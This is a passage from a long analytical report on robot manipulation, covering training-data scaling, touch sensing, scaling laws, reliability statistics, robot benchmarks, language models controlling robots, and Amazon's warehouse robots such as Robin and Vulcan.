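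The 100,000-year figure depends on the assumptions that collection won't speed up and that robots need as much data as language models do. The first assumption proved wrong within months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of handling data, or about 31 years, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. A year later, the chip company NVIDIA had a million hours, or 114 years, and released a tenth of it (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

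By this measure, the gap shrank from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold in 15 months. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that language-model datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If robot datasets doubled at that rate, they would close a 900-fold gap in about five years.

But most of the new data comes from people, not robots. Generalist fits people with wearable devices, and NVIDIA combines first-person video with head and hand tracking. This answers much of Goldberg's objection to YouTube video, because the equipment measures where the hands are. However, as O'Shei points out, it doesn't record the forces in a robot's joints or what its gripper would feel. Data from robots is still scarce. For its 2026 model, Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of human-collected data but gathered only about 7,200 hours with its own robots in homes.

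Goldberg was right that robot data was scarce, and it still is. Whether this scarcity prevents rapid progress depends on how well human data can replace robot data.

### The argument from touch

Brooks, who co-designed several generations of commercial robots and now builds wheeled warehouse machines at Robust.AI, thinks the human data leaves out the most important part, which is touch. In a September 2025 essay, he points out that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and transmit them, and which parts of a sound or picture a person needs. There is no comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so training robots on video omits a sense that people rely on whenever they use their hands.

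A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, information the robot lacked when it gripped the wet jar. Brooks also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

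The experiment shows that people rely heavily on touch, but not that a robot would have to. The person eventually lit the match, and had learned the skill with working fingertips. A reader of the essay objected that a system trained from the start on other senses might do better than someone who suddenly loses one. In reply to another reader, Brooks gave a harder case for cameras, finding an object inside a bag that you can't see into.

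Some evidence against the strong version of the argument comes from 15 household challenges that Benjie Holson, then Brooks's colleague at Robust.AI, set for robots in September 2025. Within four months, the company Physical Intelligence had shown its robots doing ten of them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the company's robots did both using only cameras. They were several times slower than people and failed about half the time, so touch may still be what makes such work fast and reliable. But robots trained on enough demonstrations got further with only cameras than either Holson or Brooks had expected.

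### The case for rapid gains

The hope that handling will now improve quickly rests largely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers add data, parameters or computing power. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments of this kind. They fitted the error rate to a power law,

error = (*A*/*D*)^α + *E*,

where *D* is the amount of data, *E* is an error that more data can't remove, and *A* is a constant. A larger α means that data helps more. If *E* is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

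| Test | Average α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 0.389 | 6 times |
| All studies | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Unseen tasks | 0.155 | nearly 90 times |

Sartor and Thompson themselves give 24 times for all studies, because they use the median instead of the average. Either way, more data helps predictably, but reaching the reliability that industry needs takes a very large amount of it. The median best success rate across the studies was 70%. Reaching 99% means cutting the error 30-fold, which at the average α would take more than 200,000 times as much data. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the typical study varied its data only tenfold.

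Companies have recently reported similar curves with far more data. Generalist found that GEN-0's errors in predicting the next movement fell as a power law across 16 sets of tasks, and that success on real robots rose as well. Its smallest models stopped improving as the data grew, but the larger ones kept improving. Xiaomi reports that its prediction errors also fell steadily with more data and larger models. The success rates on real robots are the more useful evidence, because a model that predicts a person's next movement well may still fail to complete the task.

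Generalist's next model improved much faster than the power law would predict. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its dataset grew from 270,000 to about 500,000 hours. At the average α, that growth would cut a 36% error rate to about 30%. But the error rate on a few simple tasks fell from 36% to 1%, with about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist credits both scale and better training methods, including learning from the robot's own experience. A forecast based only on the power law would have been far too pessimistic about these tasks.

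The company chose the tasks, though, and the robots had practised each one. It says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. New tasks are a harder test. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a task after a single demonstration, without retraining. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Skild AI reports that its S1 model can follow a single video of an unfamiliar task lasting up to ten minutes. These are real advances in transfer, but a warehouse whose robots succeeded 59% or even 83% of the time would need people standing by.

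Robot handling may have more room to improve through increases in computing power. Epoch AI compared training trends in August 2025 and found that the largest models for robot handling used about 1% as much compute as the largest AI models in other fields. Even that figure includes the compute used to train the language and vision models that many robot models build on. The largest training run specifically for robotics used about 10²³ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the total for Grok 4, a leading language model of the time.

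Many of the companies that build robot models could afford far more compute. Epoch AI therefore concludes that they can't yet use it effectively, perhaps because of limited data and hardware, and that progress could speed up if those limits ease. The 1% figure shows room to scale but doesn't measure how much scaling would help. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper that measured the effect of compute, with an average exponent of 0.141. If that held, 100 times as much compute would cut the error roughly in half. That would be useful, but it wouldn't raise a 70% success rate to 99%.

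Better simulation could matter more than any of these. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robot training to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. If that works, robots will be able to practice handling in simulation as easily as they now practice running. This is still a research plan, and it depends on solving the contact problems Goldberg describes.

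The case for rapid gains is strong in simple tasks that a robot can practise beforehand. It is much weaker for handling unfamiliar objects as reliably as a warehouse needs, where the best results are recent and still fall well short of that standard.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined our senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, so we perceive and move without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently and feels harder, but it needs less computation.

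The paradox explains why a robot's athletic feats mislead people. A backflip looks harder than picking up a Coke can because it is harder for people. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics".

Moravec's paradox fits the recent record poorly. Running is a sensorimotor skill, and Moravec counted mobility among the hard problems. Animals ran long before any of them used tools, so the evolutionary explanation suggests that running should be harder to engineer than skilled use of the hands, yet robots surpassed people at running first. A better guide to which skills will improve quickly is whether developers can simulate the physics accurately and score the results automatically. Running on a flat track meets both conditions, climbing over obstacles meets them less well, and handling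 soft or tangled objects meets them least well.

### What running shares with work

The cooling systems that teams developed for racing could help many working robots, because hot actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) have severely limited humanoids. One analyst told a podcast that the G1, a popular small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could once carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before stopping for 30 to 60 minutes. It now works for 5 to 15 minutes and stops for 10, according to Understanding AI. The share of time it can work has therefore risen from around 10% to between a third and 60%.

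Racing doesn't match work exactly, because a worker often has to hold still. A motor holding a robot in a crouch does no mechanical work but still draws current and heats up. When researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University operated a humanoid remotely, its motors tended to overheat within 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched. A robot that can run a half marathon could therefore still overheat while unloading a bottom shelf.

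A sprint needs a battery that delivers a lot of power for a few seconds, while a work shift needs one that supplies energy for hours. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots operate for about two hours on a charge and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours. Lighter batteries help with both sprints and shifts, but a team designing for the 100 metres has little reason to give its robot more energy than the race needs.

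Balance skills transfer more fully. A humanoid that lifts a box has to adjust as the weight pulls it forward, and practice recovering from simulated shoves prepares it well for this. Developers can train a robot to get up after a fall in the same way, since most of the physics again involves only its own body and the floor. The robot would then not need to call for help after a fall, but it could still break a jar it was carrying.

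Falls also endanger people. Brooks points out that a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass and a centre of mass twice as high, so a fall releases about 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, and Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, keeps its deployed robots in enclosures away from workers. Wheeled robots avoid much of this problem because they stay upright when the power fails.

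Racing can reveal mechanical faults early, but some faults appear only during certain movements. A few of Agility's robots began to collapse after long use because a circuit board in the leg had flexed enough that crouching disconnected a cable. Standing up pushed the cable back in. A robot that only ran might never have shown the fault.

If racing increases demand for motors, sensors and batteries, it could also make working robots cheaper. Rivière and Denain list the G1 at $13,500 and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. Understanding AI reports that a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it, so halving the price would cut the deployment cost by less than a quarter. Cheaper robots would also let more laboratories collect handling data, which may matter more than what warehouses save.

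Racing does the least to improve robot hands, because a robot can run without gripping anything. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the standard.

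## Laboratory tests of handling, and how well they carry over

Robots with two-fingered grippers can now fold laundry, turn keys and spread peanut butter in the laboratory, with success rates that range from about 10% to more than 99%. Much of the difference comes from how narrow the task is and how closely the test resembles the robot's training. A forecaster needs to know what a test involved before using its score.

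### A day of folding napkins

In April 2025 the Californian company Dyna Robotics reported that a pair of fixed robot arms had folded napkins for 24 hours without human intervention. The arms had to take each napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). They succeeded 99.4% of the time, at 60% of human speed. Part of the difficulty was separating one napkin from the stack and recovering when several came up together.

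Pierce reports a total of more than 850 napkins, while SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) reports more than 700. The higher figure is one napkin every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, the person in the comparison took about a minute per napkin. A restaurant whose staff fold faster would get a better comparison from its own timing.

A 99.4% success rate means about five failures in 850 napkins. Because there were so few failures, the true failure rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.4%.

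### How many trials a reliability claim needs

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after a clean run comes from the chance of *n* independent successes in a row, which is (1 − *q*)^*n* if each attempt fails with probability *q*. At 95% confidence, the limit is where

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows what this means for a robot working at the napkin folder's pace.

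| Success rate to establish | Trials needed, all without failure | Time at 102 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 300 | 8.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3.5 days |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 5 weeks |

Even if Dyna's robot had folded all 850 napkins perfectly, the run would have established a success rate of only about 99.65%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to establish 99.9% from about 3,000 to 4,700.

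The rule assumes that the trials resemble the robot's later work. Thousands of successful folds with one kind of napkin are weak evidence of how reliably it will fold bath towels, and a software update may introduce faults that the earlier trials could not have revealed.

Commercial use provides much larger samples. Rivière and Denain report that in three months Dyna's system at Monster Laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and that 99% passed the quality check. That is about 2,200 towels a day, with around 2,000 rejects in total. With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the 99%. But the pass rate covers only folded towels, so it doesn't measure how often a worker had to free a stuck robot.

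Dyna's robots also work in hotels, where they fold and package textiles for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. The laboratory result carried over to paid work in less than a year. It helped that the work closely resembled the test, because in both cases fixed arms folded flat, uniform pieces of cloth at a table.

### Many tasks, with a few hours of practice

Physical Intelligence attempted a much wider range of work in Holson's household challenges. The company reports an average success rate of 52% in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It collected less than nine hours of practice data for most tasks. Turning a sock inside out took about eight hours of data, made up of 176 successful examples, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*.

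The company also reports an average "task progress" of 72%, which credits a robot for the steps it finished before it failed. Partial progress helps developers see where a robot gets stuck, but it is less useful to a customer, who has to finish a half-made sandwich or start again.

The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and failed attempts add to that time. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a 52% success rate means that each completed task takes about 8 to 19 times as long as it would take a person. That doesn't include the time someone spends clearing up between attempts.

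The result is more impressive as a test of how quickly a robot can learn. The company gave the same practice data to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company's own model therefore did better because of its earlier training on other robot tasks, which is good evidence that some handling skills transfer between tasks.

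Success in a laboratory test may not carry over to new objects. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had practised on those particular locks. The table gives their figures for several laboratory tasks.

| Task and developer | Success rate | Time compared with a person | Evidence on new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
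| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About 5 times as long for simple items | A later model folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Folding harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | At least 10 times as long for jeans | As above |
| Threading laces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | About 5 times as long | None shown |
| Inserting four types of rigid connector (a research group) | 100% | 27 seconds per insertion | None shown |

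Moving from T-shirts to jeans raises the failure rate from 5% to 25%, although both tasks count as "folding laundry". A forecaster who knows only the T-shirt figure could easily overestimate how well a robot would do in a commercial laundry that takes all kinds of clothes.

### New homes and changed conditions

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model in homes that were not in its training data. The company's *π0.5* (2025) identifies generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. The robots succeeded at 50–80% of tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), which summarises an interview with two of the company's founders. Earlier methods had scored close to zero without training data from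 the home.

The model had trained on data from about 104 homes. Rivière and Denain report that it performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. This suggests that unfamiliar homes were no longer the main cause of failure, and that the robot would still have failed often in a home it knew. The founders wanted 98–99% reliability before selling to consumers. To get from 80% to 98%, they would have to eliminate nine out of ten failures.

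Such figures also depend on which tasks are tested. Stanford University's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. This figure and a 50–80% success rate can both be correct because they cover different tasks, and neither is a general success rate for housework.

The most careful study of changed conditions is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) LBM Team. It compares a specialist model trained from scratch on demonstrations of one task with a model pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks and then tuned on that same task.

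The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots and, by Rivière and Denain's count, 47,000 in simulation. The tasks ranged from moving a piece of fruit to coring an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The researchers ran the real trials blind and in random order so that their expectations could not favour one model. Each model had 50 real attempts at each task under each condition, and usually 200 in simulation.

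In familiar conditions, the tuned model was clearly better than the specialist on 3 of 16 simulated tasks. When the researchers changed the conditions, success rates fell on most tasks, but the tuned model was clearly better on 10 of the 16. Two models that look equally good in a familiar laboratory can therefore perform very differently elsewhere, so a buyer learns more from a test with unfamiliar objects than from many more trials with familiar ones.

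The tests on real robots gave weaker evidence. The tuned model was clearly better on two of three tasks in familiar conditions and on two of five in changed ones. Fifty trials can detect only large differences, because a measured success rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. With 200 trials, the range narrows to 43% to 57%.

The tuned model performed better on average, but not on every task. When asked to turn a cup upside down in simulation, it succeeded only 33.5% of the time and did worse than the specialist. In 89 of the 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. The researchers did not see this fault when they changed the conditions.

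They also made the tasks hard enough for success rates to fall near 50%, because differences between models are easiest to see there. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often robots succeed in general, as the researchers warn. They could have raised or lowered the scores by changing how much the starting positions varied.

### Language models at the controls

In autumn 2026 general-purpose language models became surprisingly good at controlling robots. Only that July, Anthropic had found that they mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but did much better when supervising a controller that engineers had already trained.

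OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra uses images from the robot's cameras to choose where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint movements. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts on a real arm, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. With so few trials, the true success rates could be as low as 75% for the block and as high as 32% for the puzzle piece, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

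Astra briefly topped RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of models built for robots. But it has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It can still move a block on a table this way, but it would be too slow to catch a slipping jar. The model is also too large to run on the robot, so a lost internet connection could stop the work.

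In November, a newer version took part in a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test worked as follows:

1. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, in a different scene each time.
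2. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.
3. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

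If those walks all counted as full successes, four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A forecast about laundry should therefore use the laundry result rather than the 61% overall success rate.

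The conveyor result is more encouraging for factories, because the robot had to place a part accurately in rooms it had not seen. But ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 26% (the 3/*n* approximation gives 30%, but it is rough for so few attempts). The robot was also simulated.

Real robots remain much harder for language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. A single attempt therefore took about three minutes and cost about $11.50, which is roughly what a completed task would cost if every attempt succeeded.

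Playground, a startup that evaluates robot models, also found that progress sped up sharply. It combines many benchmarks into one index and measures a model's odds of outscoring a rival. The leader's odds improved 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. In those three months, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025.

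If the recent pace continues for a year, Playground forecasts that the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The choice between these forecasts depends heavily on two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which together raised the best model's odds of success about fivefold within eight days. Eight days is too short to establish a trend, but the gain is real, so results from early 2026 are a poor guide to what robots can do now.

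### Shared tests on real robots

Companies usually choose their own tasks, objects and scoring, so their success rates are hard to compare. The robotics blogger itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that there are many benchmarks but few leaderboards that anyone keeps up to date. One reason is the expense, since a robot test needs a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back, while a language-model test can run on a server overnight.

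RoboArena shares this work among several laboratories. Testers run two models on the same task without knowing which is which, then record which did better. Software converts these comparisons into ratings similar to those used in chess. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, a model from the Chinese startup Spirit AI took first place in mid-2026 with 1,924 points, two days after an Nvidia model reached the top with 1,881.

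On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 43-point lead means the Spirit model would win about 56% of comparisons. The ratings don't measure how often either robot finishes the job, since a model can win most of its comparisons by failing less badly than its rivals.

The PhAIL test, launched in April 2026, comes closer to measuring what a warehouse manager needs to know. Positronic Robotics, which runs it, tuned four robot models to move items between bins on real hardware (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *PhAIL ranks top robotics foundation models on real hardware*). The company also measured a person doing the work by hand and a person operating the robot remotely.

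A person operating the robot remotely uses the same arm and gripper as the model, so if the person can work quickly and the model can't, the hardware is not what holds the model back. The company summed up the first round in the title of its PhAIL announcement, "We Measured How Good Robot AI Actually Is. It's Not." The company argues that household tests are a poor guide to commercial work, where a robot may repeat one operation hundreds or thousands of times a day.

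DexBench, a proposal from June 2026, starts from jobs in industry. Ryu, Ahn and Cho, in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, rate each task on two scales. One covers how hard the object is to perceive and control, from rigid parts to materials that change shape. The other covers the kind of skill the task needs, which may be:

- finding a grip that works on varied shapes
- making contact in exactly the right place
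- acting at the right moment
- sensing force, for example to notice a slip
- dividing a job into steps and recovering from a failed one.

Lifting a box from a shelf requires one of these five skills, while seating an electrical connector requires all of them. The three authors, who work for the robotics company RLWRLD, break handling down into 18 basic tasks and combine these into about 80 test cases, which they say cover most of the handling in manufacturing, logistics and services.

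A buyer could check whether a robot can do the basic tasks that a particular production line needs, which would be much more useful than an overall score. If a robot has mastered 15 of the 18 basic tasks and a job needs five of them, chosen at random, the chance that the robot can do all five is only about 35%. DexBench's value will also depend on whether robot makers publish their results, including the bad ones.

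### From simulation to real robots

Simulated tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times, so developers want to use them to predict how a model will do on real robots. They usually check how well the tests predict this by calculating a correlation, which is close to 1 if the models that do best in simulation also do best in reality. According to the itcanthink blog, results on PolaRiS, a simulated benchmark, correlate well with real performance.

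A high correlation helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't mean the simulated success rate is accurate. If every model succeeded half as often on a real robot as in simulation, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet a model that scored 90% in simulation would succeed only 45% of the time in reality. To predict output, a forecaster also has to know how large that drop is and whether it stays the same across tasks.

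Training can also weaken the link between test scores and real performance. Genesis AI's *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* explains that when a model is trained and tested in the same simulator, a better score may only mean that it has adapted to the simulator's physics. The company therefore keeps simulated data out of its initial training while it checks how well its simulator predicts real results.

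The rules of a test can also create a gap between simulated and real results. On two tasks, TRI's robots did better in reality than in simulation, though the researchers had expected the reverse because simulation is more predictable. In one task, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator stopped attempts at a fixed time limit, while a person decided when to end the real ones. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. They have not explained the result for the other task, moving a kiwi fruit.

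Time limits matter even more for language models. The Joint Research Team's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 benchmarks and allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. The researchers then tried it on eight real robot set-ups and found "substantial gaps". A simulator can pause while the model computes its next action, and the model can try again if it fails. With a real robot, extra time often can't make up for a failed attempt, because a dropped glass stays broken. The team has built a prototype test that keeps the clock running while the model computes.

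The tools a model receives also affect its score. On LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark, Astra succeeded 61.1% of the time with only ordinary camera images. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 77.8% with software that measured depth and suggested grasps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026). Comparing the two scores would therefore partly compare the models' tools.

RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, measured several such effects in October 2026. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that noise or an obstruction in the camera image lowered the scores of all four language models tested. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost four times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer can't assume that a dirty lens will lower every model's score by the same amount.

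In another experiment, the testers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Measuring only the success rate would have missed most of the damage. All four language models did worse than a specialised robot model at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring, though they were better at following instructions and judging space.

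Results on other kinds of tests can help predict robot control for a while. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding skill and their robot control, presumably because they control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by about nine. A forecast based on coding scores would have missed the largest improvement of the year.

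### What a chosen video can show

Many claims about robots rest on a video, and companies can choose which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time, as Astra did with the puzzle piece, has an 88% chance of producing at least one perfect clip in 20 attempts. A viewer who sees only that clip can't tell this robot from one that succeeds every time. The clip shows that the robot has done the task at least once, which is useful to know if nobody had managed it before.

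Editing can also hide failures within a longer task. A company can film each step until it works and join the best takes, so that a robot that has never completed the whole job appears to do it smoothly. Rivière and Denain found that companies also often speed up their videos, by as much as ten times for some bedroom-tidying robots. A viewer may then think a half-hour job takes three minutes.

An uncut video at normal speed is much better evidence, and Rivière and Denain gave Figure credit for publishing an hour of parcel sorting in this form. But a company can still film on several days and publish only the best hour. To rule this out, it would have to announce the test in advance or publish the results of every attempt.

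## Warehouses: picking, sorting and moving goods

Warehouse software records every item that a robot picks, drops or gives up on, and these records are better evidence than a selected video. Amazon has published some of them for its robot arms. By October 2026 the company had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand could handle goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's summary of an interview with Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice president for robotics. Arms therefore make up less than 1% of the fleet, and most of the other robots carry things.

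Applying Epoch AI's five-stage scale to individual robots gives roughly this picture:

| Job | Robot | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shelves | Amazon's Hercules | Production deployment | Take the items off the shelves |
| Unloading trailers | Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Production deployment | Bring the robot to the trailer |
| Lifting parcels from a pile | Amazon's Robin | Production deployment | – |
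| Stowing items on shelves | Amazon's Vulcan Stow | Pilot in 2025, since expanding | Check and feed in the items, pick up dropped ones |
| Picking single items from shelves | Amazon's Vulcan Pick | Pilot in 2025 | Pick whatever the robot can't |
| Sorting parcels on a belt | Humanoids from Figure and Robotera | Between laboratory and pilot | – |

### Carrying shelves and unloading trailers

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, a company whose low robots slide under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker. The worker no longer has to walk the aisles but still picks out every item. The robots avoid the handling problem because they lift a whole shelf the same way whether it holds books or shampoo. Hercules, a later model, carries about 567 kg, has half as many parts as its predecessor and is about 20 cm high instead of 30. Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months in 2017.

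Mobile robots like these have the same advantages as the sprinters in Beijing, namely a flat floor, a known layout and nothing to grip. They move on wheels, so faster legs would not help them. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled one that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The prompts make the robot easier to direct but don't enable it to pick up products. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing mobile robots, describes the same division of work at e-commerce sites, where robots carry totes (plastic crates) between the shelves and the packing stations. People do the picking and packing, because no gripper can handle every product reliably.

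Stretch is an arm on a mobile base that moves heavy cardboard boxes from a container onto a conveyor. Rivière and Denain report that it works in the clothing company Gap's warehouses and appears to be faster than people, though this is an impression, not a timed comparison. It is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee must bring it to each trailer. They estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years, that is $60,000 to $100,000 a year before maintenance, so the robot is worth buying only for a site with enough trailers to keep it busy.

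### Robin and two million picks

Robin uses suction cups to lift parcels one at a time from a jumbled pile on a conveyor and place them on mobile robots. Engineers first gave it simple rules, such as taking the largest or highest parcel. But a large parcel may have smaller ones on top of it, and the highest point in the pile may be the corner of a mostly buried parcel. Amazon then trained a model on records of past picks to predict which grasp was most likely to work.

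In a production test that Amazon reported in 2023, the best set of rules succeeded in 92.28% of picks and the learned model in 93.73%, with about 1.16 million picks each. The learned model failed about a fifth less often, and the samples are far too large for chance to explain the difference. It still failed on about one pick in 16, which was good enough for a fleet that had already handled more than two billion packages. Amazon could probably accept this rate because a robot can often try again when a parcel slips off the suction cup.

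In November 2024, Robin was working in dozens of warehouses, while Amazon's other new systems were in testing or not yet in wide use, according to ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots*. One of these systems, Sparrow, handles individual items before packing. At a Houston warehouse, it combines stock from half-empty containers so that only full ones go back to storage. Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow now uses a foundation model to handle the variety of products.

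### How Vulcan stows an item by touch

Vulcan's task is harder than Robin's. Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric shelving units called pods, which are open only at the front. Elastic bands across each of a pod's bins keep items from falling out when the pod moves. A robot can hardly put anything in without touching the bands, the walls or the other items. Amazon's workers stow items in these bins more than 14 billion times a year.

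Hudson and colleagues describe the robot's method:

1. Cameras photograph the pod, and software estimates how much room each bin has behind its bands.
2. The software matches one of up to 32 waiting items to a bin, weighing the chance of success against the time the attempt would take.
3. One arm hooks the bands out of the way.
4. If the bin is crowded, a second arm slides a thin aluminium plank into it and pushes the contents to one side.
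5. Small conveyor belts inside the gripper feed the item into the gap.

A sensor at the base of the plank measures force along three axes and twisting force around them. The robot pushes with a set force and adjusts its motion 500 times a second. The plank keeps moving if it meets a T-shirt, which squashes, but stops if it meets a row of tightly packed books. The robot then compares the width of the gap with the width of the item in its gripper. If the item won't fit, the robot returns it to the queue.

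The measurements also help with the next item for that bin. Estimates from the cameras alone were too low by 36 mm on average, because a picture doesn't show how far the contents will compress. When the robot could also use measurements from an earlier stow, the average error fell almost to zero. Individual estimates were still unreliable, because the standard deviation only fell from 40 mm to 34 mm.

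Vulcan gives some support to Brooks's view that robots need touch to handle objects well. But it works with only a few force sensors on metal tools, far fewer than the thousands of receptors in a human hand. Its sense of touch works worst on soft objects, which don't transmit force consistently. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and fell out, and the robot could not detect the problem by touch.

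### Vulcan's speed against people

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than the 243 stowed by people working on the same floor. The robots had been designed for 300 an hour, and in a separate test one robot station averaged 308 with the same planning method. A forecaster who used the test result would overestimate a month's output by more than a third. The test average may leave out time that the monthly figure includes.

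Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Robot could not stow the item but kept hold of it | 9.3% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Something was damaged | 0.2% |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out of its bin | 0.8% |

In a working warehouse, the robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when the item could go straight into free space. When it first had to push other items aside, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, so it failed more than three times as often. Difficulty with contact also limits training in simulation.

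A person has to deal with each dropped or damaged item. If the March rate and the 100,000 attempts describe the same performance, each robot made about 261 attempts an hour and dropped or damaged about ten items an hour, or one every six minutes. Hudson and colleagues write that expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce such defects, and warn that even a low rate of damage can make the system commercially unviable.

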